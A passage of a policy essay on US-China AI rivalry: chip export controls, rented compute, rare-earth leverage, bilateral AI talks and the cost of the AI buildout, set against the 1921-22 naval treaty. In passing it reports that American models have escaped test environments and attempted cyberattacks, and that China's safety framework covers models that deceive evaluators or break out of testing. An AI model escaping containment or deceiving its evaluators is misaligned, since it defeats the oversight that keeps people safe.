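ChinaTalk measures the effect in months of compute delay, so a three-month delay means China reaches in June the level of compute it would otherwise have reached in March. The model includes installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. In the model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

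At that rate, stopping half of the rented compute would set China back between five and six months, and stopping a fifth would set it back just over two. The share that officials stop depends on the scope of the rule, how many licences they approve and how many chips leak through. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

Withholding chips is a smaller threat than the American lead in compute suggests, because Chinese firms can improve their models in ways that chip controls don't prevent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the American laboratories' roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of around 13 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, the practice of training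 a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese firms also gain from published research and from cheaper versions of training materials that American laboratories have already paid for.

The same article concludes that the United States could slow its own laboratories without losing the lead, and may not need an agreement with China to do it. If that is right, chip controls could protect the American lead during a slowdown even if they never persuaded China to sign an agreement. But China would then keep developing AI with no agreed limit, which a compute treaty is supposed to prevent.

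### Chips that Beijing turned away

China's behaviour over the past year raises doubt about how much it fears losing American chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. By July very few had shipped, according to an American trade official, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) had already concluded that China did not want the chips.

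Chinese companies evidently wanted American chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than 2 million H200s. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million more for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented compute. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Beijing seems to object to American chips mainly where they would take sales from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. It may also have been bargaining when it reportedly banned purchases of another Nvidia chip because domestic ones had supposedly caught up. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* points out that the news came just before a trade call between Xi and Trump.

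Even so, the Chinese government would have to sign any compute limit, and it has shown that it will accept a chip shortage for the sake of self-reliance. An offer to sell more chips may therefore win very few concessions. A threat to cut off compute that Chinese laboratories already rent would probably be more effective, because the government has so far let them depend on rented compute.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

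Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities, because scarcity motivates it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note, likewise says that the American controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's push for self-reliance. On this view, a threat to restrict chip supplies loses force each time the United States makes it, because China prepares for the next one.

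Supporters of the controls reply that China would build its own chips anyway. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* said that China was already investing in Huawei's chips and would continue to do so regardless of what Nvidia was allowed to sell. Rhodium's analysis partly supports this reply. If the United States relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has another reason to improve them, since each advance also brings better imports. So selling and withholding chips can both encourage domestic production. Controls on chipmaking tools at least make that production harder.

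Outsiders can't easily tell how quickly China can catch up. In 2025, estimates of Huawei's annual AI chip output ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000, partly because Huawei had secretly obtained components from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, through other companies. The November rule tightens checks on such orders.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* offers a different reason for doubt. It estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States was tightening its export controls. Schiffer (2026) goes further, arguing in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But the controls of those years largely did not restrict rented compute, so the narrowing gap is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States cut off that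 access. If distillation explains much of China's progress, that progress has also depended on American laboratories staying ahead.

If China is becoming less dependent on American compute, the United States has reason to bargain soon. It also has reason to threaten a cutoff rather than carry one out, because an actual cutoff would push Chinese firms to find substitutes. McFaul makes a related point about trade in general in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, arguing that a China completely independent of the American economy would have less to lose by invading Taiwan.

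### Rare earths

China can withhold exports too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a round of tariff increases, it put seven of them under export control. The United States restricted the H20 shortly afterwards. Chinese limits on rare earth licences then threatened production lines around the world. In July the administration reversed the H20 decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested this was in return for magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

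A clearer exchange followed on 30 October 2025, when the United States agreed to suspend a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China agreed to pause new limits on rare earths (TBPN Digest, 2025, *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze*). Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks the rare earth controls frightened Washington into a less aggressive technology policy. Estevez expected the truce to prevent any significant change in American export controls during 2026, but that prediction proved wrong in November.

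These episodes show that governments can trade export controls quickly, and how a rival can cancel the leverage. The United States lifted or suspended its restrictions to regain supplies that China had been selling before, and gained no limit on Chinese AI. To get a compute limit, it would need to threaten something that China could not offset by withholding minerals.

Beijing condemned the November rule and promised "the necessary steps" to protect its interests. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics told The Straits Times that these might include tighter controls on critical minerals, which would all but end the truce. Fedasiuk thinks retaliation would be awkward because it would contradict China's claim that its laboratories do not depend on foreign compute, but that may not deter Beijing. American policy towards Japan after the naval treaties lapsed is also a warning. The United States cut off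 Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 to stop its expansion in Asia, and Japan went to war that December.

### A control that nobody offers to lift

Rhodium distinguishes foundational controls, which a government imposes to hold back a rival's technology, from transactional ones, which it imposes to bargain with. Only transactional controls can be traded for a compute limit, just as a buildout gives leverage only if its owner is willing to stop building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* leaves little room for such a trade. It recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure, and doubts that Beijing is willing to make robust commitments on AI safety and keep them.

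AI Frontiers suggests a more adjustable policy, in which the United States would match the quality of the chips it exports to that of China's own chips to keep a fixed advantage in compute. Officials could reduce that advantage as part of a deal. But if they kept it fixed, as the proposal describes, China would remain permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject.

The administration has kept chip controls out of its diplomacy with China on AI. After the May summit, the US trade representative said the controls had not come up. Before the Asia-Pacific meetings in China in November, a senior White House official reportedly said they were not open to negotiation. Yet the administration had already eased controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue and a truce over rare earths. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get the next restriction eased too,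 by conceding less than a limit on its AI development.

The US could fairly easily turn the November rule into an offer, because the rule is an interim measure and the Commerce Department could tie its case-by-case approvals to a Chinese commitment without asking Congress. But Congress may take away that freedom. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July that three bills on chip exports to China were likely to enter the Senate's annual defence bill, and in November Fahy expected the final version, due in December, to include restrictions on remote access. A president can suspend a rule as part of a bargain, but might need to persuade Congress before lifting a restriction written into law.

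## The case that agreement comes from shared danger

Building more data centers and withholding chips would both work, if at all, by making China worse off for refusing limits. But rivals might also limit a technology because both fear it. In that case the United States would not need to make China's position worse, since an unlimited race already threatens both countries. A larger buildout could even do harm by making the weaker side more suspicious and giving it a reason to hurry.

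### How fear could lead to a limit

If data centers earn a profit, as in the last version of the worked example, a freeze is worthwhile for both countries only if they want to avoid a danger. Fear therefore has to be a stronger motive for limiting AI than it was for limiting battleships. An unfinished battleship posed no threat to the country building it, but American models have already escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

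Some of these dangers would cross borders whichever country caused them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes this case in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). She is most concerned about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. She also warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, which could turn an accident into a crisis. A lead in compute offers little protection against such a mistake.

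The Cold War partly supports this view. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year that fear led them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and sign a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they kept adding missiles and did not agree to limit the numbers until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

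### Ferguson's argument for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to reach a détente based on arms control for AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper from June 2026, accepts much of what supporters of an American lead believe. It puts the United States ahead in chips and models and repeats Anthropic's claim that the country could have eleven times China's compute. But Ferguson thinks this advantage makes the situation more dangerous.

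Ferguson compares the situation to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in the spring of 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. One flaw it found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. So for at least six months, the United States would have a powerful means of cyberattack that China lacked. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear that it would be used.

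A government in that position might act before the gap widens. Ferguson expects it to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. Ferguson adds that American threats to destroy the factories would be hard to believe if the American lead in compute depended on them. On this argument, the buildout both frightens China and makes Taiwan a more valuable target.

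The worked example can include this possibility if we suppose that B could disrupt A's chip supply, and that this gamble is worth 30 to B after allowing for the risk of war. That is less than the 42.4 B would have if A had no construction programme, but more than the 26.6 it can expect once A is building. B will then hold back only if A offers a freeze for a payment of less than 7.5. Supporters of an American lead would keep building without offering a freeze on any terms. On Ferguson's reasoning, this puts China under pressure that it has no peaceful way to relieve.

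Ferguson offers little evidence that China might take such a gamble. He infers Beijing's fear mostly from its position, and quotes an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that calls for defensive measures, namely research into the risks of new technologies and protection of strategic assets. If China can match Mythos within 18 months, waiting would also be far safer than a confrontation over Taiwan, although Ferguson could reply that American models will have improved again by then.

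Ferguson's reasoning about timing is also doubtful. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because being behind exposes it to attack. The Soviet Union was similarly exposed in 1946, when the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. Moscow refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. China today also seems unwilling to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons while it is behind. When Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed in November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) called three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the other two.

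The deal Ferguson wants would not necessarily limit compute. He proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. He also wants the leading AI companies to agree not to release ever more advanced models to the public. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons, and the superpowers needed separate talks to limit their own. The United States and China could likewise prevent others from getting dangerous models while both continued to build data centers.

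### Sheehan's case for acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, worries mainly that neither country knows how to keep advanced AI safe, whereas Ferguson worries mainly that one will attack the other. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are "probably not possible right now". He expects each government to reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, which he calls "AI safety in parallel".

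Talks could still help each side learn better ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge might help a rival build more capable models, but Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Talks would also show each side how well the other understands the dangers. American officials can't take a Chinese promise on trust, but over a long discussion they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan expects that without this contact, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is racing ahead with no regard for safety.

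Sheehan firmly opposes using the talks to bargain. If Chinese officials will improve safety only in return for looser chip controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away, because half-hearted safety work done as a concession would fail. This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's plan to trade relief from throttling for a slowdown. Sheehan's objection is convincing for testing, since a developer can run tests without taking them seriously. It has less force against a compute limit, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the owner is sincere. Japan, for example, scrapped battleships even though many of its naval officers resented the treaty ratio that limited its fleet.

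Acting in parallel works for measures that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing. Testing is one of them, but slowing down probably isn't. In the original example, A loses by stopping alone, and it would still be exposed to an accident in B's data centers. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough. His argument gives both governments a reason to talk, but it does little to show that fear will lead them to limit compute.

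### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at five main meetings since 2024.

| Meeting | What the governments agreed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | China objected to American chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Not part of the agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To begin a government dialogue on AI | Chip controls did not come up, according to the US trade representative |
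| Washington, September 2026 | To hold the next dialogue by November and create a channel for reporting serious incidents | The reported terms included no limit |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump, and human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Neither government's account mentioned a limit |

The Geneva meeting disappointed the Americans. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought they cared less than the Americans about AI that could match humans at any mental task, and so found warnings about losing control of it rather abstract.

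Accounts of the nuclear agreement differ. The Los Angeles Times describes a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, Xiao and colleagues describe a narrower principle that nuclear weapons should remain under human control, and consider a complete ban on AI in command systems unrealistic. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. Progress was slow even after the Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, Bessent said he had held only limited discussions at a meeting of finance ministers because China's lead official on AI was absent, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*.

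The Washington summit later that month produced the most definite commitments, but it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. Bessent told CNBC that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this principle. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day without giving details. At the same press conference, he promised to keep pushing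 for data centers in the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so he evidently did not think the guardrails would require him to stop the buildout.

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit near Miami. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) gives the summit dates as 14–15 December.

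### American lead or mutual alarm

Bessent credits the American lead for China's willingness to talk. Officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times before the Beijing summit instead credited alarm in both capitals over Mythos. The two explanations are hard to separate because Mythos was both dangerous and American. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair", which sounds more like distress at falling behind than fear of a common danger.

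But an American lead explains only why China might want talks. The United States was also ahead in 2024 and 2025, and the Trump administration showed little interest until Mythos appeared. Alarm seems the better explanation for the American change of mind, while either could explain China's. The size of the lead doesn't clearly favor either explanation. If the lead shrank as much as Asia Society estimates, China became keener on talks as it narrowed, which is the opposite of what Bessent's explanation implies. ChinaTalk's larger estimate of the remaining lead weakens this point.

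Better evidence may come when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic estimates will happen by late 2027. If China joined the dialogue because of the American lead, its interest should fade as the gap closes. If it joined because of the danger, its interest should last or grow, because Chinese officials would then have a model of their own to worry about. Records of what China requests in the dialogue would also help. Requests for chips would suggest that the lead was the reason, while requests for testing methods and incident reports would suggest that the danger was.

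The most convincing sign of fear would be a government restricting its own developers without getting anything in return. China moved a little in this direction on 14 September 2026, when it released the third version of its AI safety framework. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that this version covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. This is a real change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegates had treated such dangers as academic. But the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to monitor training, so it is much weaker evidence of fear than a binding limit on Chinese training runs would be.

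### China's reasons for not slowing down

On the day China released its framework, its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American executives who wanted to slow AI development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. He also said that AI affects the well-being of all humanity, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

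The executives' proposal came with conditions that China was bound to dislike. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and wanted to keep restricting chip sales to China. Zhao points out that Guo was responding to this framing and took no position on any specific way of slowing down. Guo's response therefore doesn't show how China would treat a proposal for equal limits without the chip controls.

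Chinese officials also object that rich countries could use AI rules to protect their position. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). At the Security Council on 23 September, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Yicai's Chinese summary of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), adds that he called on countries to give equal weight to development and security, improve regulation and emergency response, and show restraint in military AI to avoid an arms race.

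China's official position is therefore that governments should manage the risks while development continues. This position suits China, which is behind and sees AI as a source of economic growth and national power. An editorial in the state-run Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, was more blunt and claimed that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of the technology, using the shared danger as a reason to include China rather than to slow down.

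The American government did not want a slowdown either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same Security Council meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause. American companies had made the proposal that China criticised in September, and their government rejected it too.

### Who has to give up more

Even if both governments became frightened enough to want a limit, they would still have to agree on how much compute each could have. Similarly, Japan wanted to stop building warships in 1921 but still contested its naval ratio.

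The worked example shows how much the two countries would still have to settle even if both feared the danger. In the version where data centers earn a profit, A gets 76.4 without a deal and B gets 29.6. A now holds 62.5 per cent of the two countries' compute. Suppose a deal would halt all new building, remove the danger and fix each country's share by having one of them retire chips. The table shows which shares for A would leave both countries better off than no deal.

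| Value of removing the danger | Shares for A that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 to both countries | None |
| 20 to A, 0 to B | 56 to 70 per cent |
| 0 to A, 20 to B | 76 to 90 per cent |
| 20 to both countries | 56 to 90 per cent |

Fear makes a deal possible, but when both countries are afraid, the deal could give A anything from a modest lead to near-total dominance. A would accept equal shares only if removing the danger were worth more than 26.4 to it. If only one country is afraid, it gets much worse terms, so each has a reason to appear less worried than it is.

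This makes official statements about AI risk hard to interpret. The Chinese delegates in Geneva may have thought runaway AI was far-fetched, or may have known that showing concern would weaken their position. Remler doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times also describes a pattern of China presenting itself as behind to win easier terms, as American officials now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Trump's description of the dangers as a "hoax" would likewise suit a president who did not want to make concessions for an agreement, whatever he privately believed.

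Neither government has offered to take on more of the burden. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen support that reading. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The agreements since 2024 have avoided this dispute because a hotline or a rule on human control applies equally to both countries, whereas a compute cap would have to set a figure for each.

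## Whether AI spending strains governments as battleships did

The cost of battleships helped end the race to build them, and Japan's budget shows why. The government planned to spend about 1,560 million yen in fiscal year 1921–22. A Dutch diplomatic report reproduced by Warships Research (2022) gives the navy's share as 499 million yen, or 32 per cent, and army spending brought the military's share to about half. Hamaguchi Osachi, an opposition politician who later became prime minister, complained that the armed forces would cost ten million yen more than the government raised in taxes. Parliament passed the budget in March 1921. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that lawmakers attached a warning that public discipline was deteriorating as people found it harder to make a living.

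Japan's military took more than a quarter of government spending throughout the half-century to 1945, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The planned fleet of sixteen capital ships threatened to raise that share much further. According to the blog Friar Musings (2026), the vice minister of finance warned Katō, the navy minister, that building the fleet would take 20 to 30 per cent of the national budget and that running it afterwards would take a similar share.

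Britain was also short of money. The war had raised its national debt from about £650 million to more than £7 billion. In August 1921 the government appointed a committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a former head of the Admiralty, to find savings. The committee proposed cutting £21 million from a naval budget of about £81 million.

In the United States, Congress and the public pressed the government to economise. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Harding took office intending to finish the 1916 programme, but Congress then voted overwhelmingly for Senator William Borah's resolution calling for talks to reduce naval spending substantially. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, other Americans wanted to spend the money on projects at home.

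American leverage alone can't explain the treaty, because all three governments were under pressure to save money. In November 1921, about three months before the treaty was signed, the Japanese government had already cut its naval estimate for 1922–23 from 479 million yen to 394 million. The finance minister claimed that the cut would not affect the fleet programme, but the Dutch naval staff did not believe him. Takahashi Korekiyo, the prime minister, later told parliament that thanks to the conference Japan could lower its military spending and have "a little surplus for the future".

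Battleship spending strained Britain and Japan more than the United States, which could best afford a race. The National Interest suggests that if Britain and Japan had refused limits, Harding would have had an easier time getting the ships through Congress. The American threat to keep building therefore depended partly on the other two running out of money first.

### What the AI buildout costs

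Estimates of the American buildout differ mainly in what they count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that four large technology companies have announced for 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Both totals include spending abroad and some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

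Economists measuring AI spending as a share of the national economy usually count buildings and equipment instead. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, uses American investment in data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Goldman Sachs has forecast spending on AI hardware and intellectual property, according to *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates the cost of building prospective American data centers.

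| What the figure covers | Amount | Share of US GDP | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | – | October 2026 |
| The same four companies and SpaceX (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Up to $828 billion | – | October 2026 |
| Data centers and their equipment, current annual rate (Furman) | About $840 billion | About 2.5% | November 2026 |
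| AI hardware and intellectual property, annual rate at the end of 2027 (Goldman Sachs) | $1.4 trillion | Nearly 4% | November 2026 |
| Yearly average for 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | About $1.3 trillion | 3.6% | September 2026 |

About half of Furman's 2.5 per cent is above the 2015–2022 trend, and the rest is roughly what firms would have spent on computing anyway. The last two rows are projections that assume the boom continues.

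Japan's national output in 1921 was roughly 15 billion yen, so its navy cost about 3 per cent of output. The American AI buildout is therefore about as large, relative to the economy, as the navy Japan was struggling to afford. But taxpayers paid for the Japanese navy, while companies are paying for nearly all of the data centers. If Congress had to fund the buildout, the bill for 2026 would be more than four-fifths of US defence spending.

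### How the companies pay for it

Until this year, the largest companies could pay for their construction from what their businesses earned. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and made $556.9 billion in capital investments. This was the first time in data going back to 2011 that they had invested more than they took in. They also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, so about $65 billion had to come from reserves, borrowing or selling shares.

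This gap is less than an eighth of what the companies invested, but they are borrowing more than its size suggests. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) puts their bond sales at about $120 billion in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They sold more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

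Other borrowing never appears as debt in the companies' accounts. A developer borrows to build a data center, and a technology company promises to rent it for many years. Lenders lend because they trust the tenant to pay. According to Fortune (2026), the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of commitments by the five companies in February 2026, including $662 billion for data center leases that had not yet begun. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements make it harder to see who would lose money if demand for AI fell short.

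How much more the companies will need to borrow depends on how fast they keep building. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which their capital spending grows by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent. Another year at those rates would widen the nine-month gap between the two from $14 billion to almost $280 billion. However, CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Capital Economics that implies spending will grow by only about 25 per cent in 2027, which would keep the gap below $30 billion.

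### What a halt would cost

The powers saved money by scrapping battleships because a battleship earned nothing and cost money every year for crews, fuel and repairs. A data center has running costs too, but customers pay to use it. A company that stopped building would give up that income and might still owe rent and payments to suppliers.

The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports that Meta's accounts show $89.5 billion of assets under construction, mostly data centers and related infrastructure. These unfinished projects are probably the closest modern counterpart to the unfinished ships on Hughes's list. Meta might recover more of its money than the navy did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment that the owner could in principle move or sell. But if a treaty stopped construction everywhere, few buyers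 would have anywhere to install that equipment.

A halt would also reduce American output. Furman estimates, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6 per cent. If the construction and the stock market gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman stresses that this result comes from just one model, but it suggests that the country could bear a negotiated halt fairly easily. A president today would still have to defend the lost output, while Harding could offer taxpayers a saving.

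Some Americans would gain from a slower buildout. Furman finds that private investment other than data centers and their equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24. Construction other than data centers and power is down 13 per cent in a year. The AI boom is probably not the only cause, but it adds to demand in an economy with little spare capacity, which pushes up interest rates and makes it more expensive to build a factory or a house. The strain falls mostly on private borrowers, and affects the government indirectly through the interest on its debt.

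### Whether the data centers will pay for themselves

In the worked example, once new units earned a profit, a freeze was worthwhile only if it avoided a danger. So it matters a great deal that nobody knows whether AI data centers will earn back their cost.

Demand is strong. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 per cent. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company still could not meet all the demand. None of 180 technology executives surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut spending on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

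But costs are also growing, and because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, the equipment it buys today will reduce its reported profits for several years. Capital Economics estimates that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify sustained spending at this level, and considers revenue that high very unlikely. The rating agency S&P expects Meta to spend $71 billion more than it takes in from its operations in 2027 and to borrow to cover its entire shortfall in 2028. Meta disputes the assessment.

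Investors have become more doubtful than customers. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large builders to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to increase their capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

These investors somewhat resemble the taxpayers of 1921. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research suggesting that companies competing for future profits can invest exceptionally large sums even when the outcome is very uncertain. If so, each company may be building partly because the others are, much as the three navies built in response to one another. None would want to stop alone and lose its customers, but all might be better off if a treaty stopped them together. A freeze would also make existing data centers scarcer and let their owners charge customers more. The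 companies could therefore be less hostile to a limit than their building plans suggest.

AI companies are still choosing to build more compute. A government that asked them to stop would be asking them to give up profits they expect, and it could not reassure them by saying that those profits might never come.

### China's money, chips and power

Figures for China are older and less certain. In June 2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, or $84–98 billion. About 400 billion yuan would come from the government, and most of the rest from large internet companies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. The state also set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the chip industry in 2024, the third of its kind. These sums cover different periods and probably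 overlap, so adding them would be misleading.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts capital spending by the five American companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, at least four times the Chinese estimate. The comparison is rough, because the American figure includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out smaller firms. The Chinese government evidently pays for a much larger part of its country's buildout than the American government does, but its estimated spending on AI was equivalent to only a little over 1 per cent of China's 2025 national budget of about 29.7 trillion yuan. By comparison, Japan spent almost a third of its budget on its navy in 1921.

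The supply of advanced chips is probably the tightest limit on China's AI buildout. Money does not seem to be holding it back. Chinese companies have tried to buy far more American chips than the two governments have let them have, which they would hardly have done if they couldn't pay. Electricity is also unlikely to be the main limit, since China generates more than twice as much as the United States.

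Chip controls weaken the case for outspending China, because they stop it from spending itself into difficulty. Japan could have built more battleships by spending more, so each new American ship made it more expensive to keep up. Under chip controls, China can't easily turn extra money into advanced chips. A larger American buildout therefore widens the gap in compute but doesn't force Beijing to choose between AI and its other priorities.

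The strain would be greater if China could buy all the chips it wanted and tried to match the United States. The American companies' 2025 spending was equivalent to about a tenth of China's budget, and they have roughly doubled it since. But Chinese companies would pay part of the cost. China might also decide it didn't need to match the American total, since its models are not far behind despite using much less compute.

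A race could still cost China a good deal in other ways. Its government pays for chip factories as well as data centers, and a factory that makes inferior chips might never recover its costs once better chips were available. But Beijing wants those factories so that it can depend less on the United States, and a compute limit would not necessarily persuade it to stop paying for them.

### How the bill could reach governments

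Several things could make AI as heavy a burden on governments as battleships were, the simplest being a fall in AI companies' revenue. If customers bought less computing than the companies expected, the companies would pay less tax and their share prices would probably fall. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October 2026, partly because of worries about AI spending. But an American company would normally respond by building less, and the government would have no construction costs of its own to cut.

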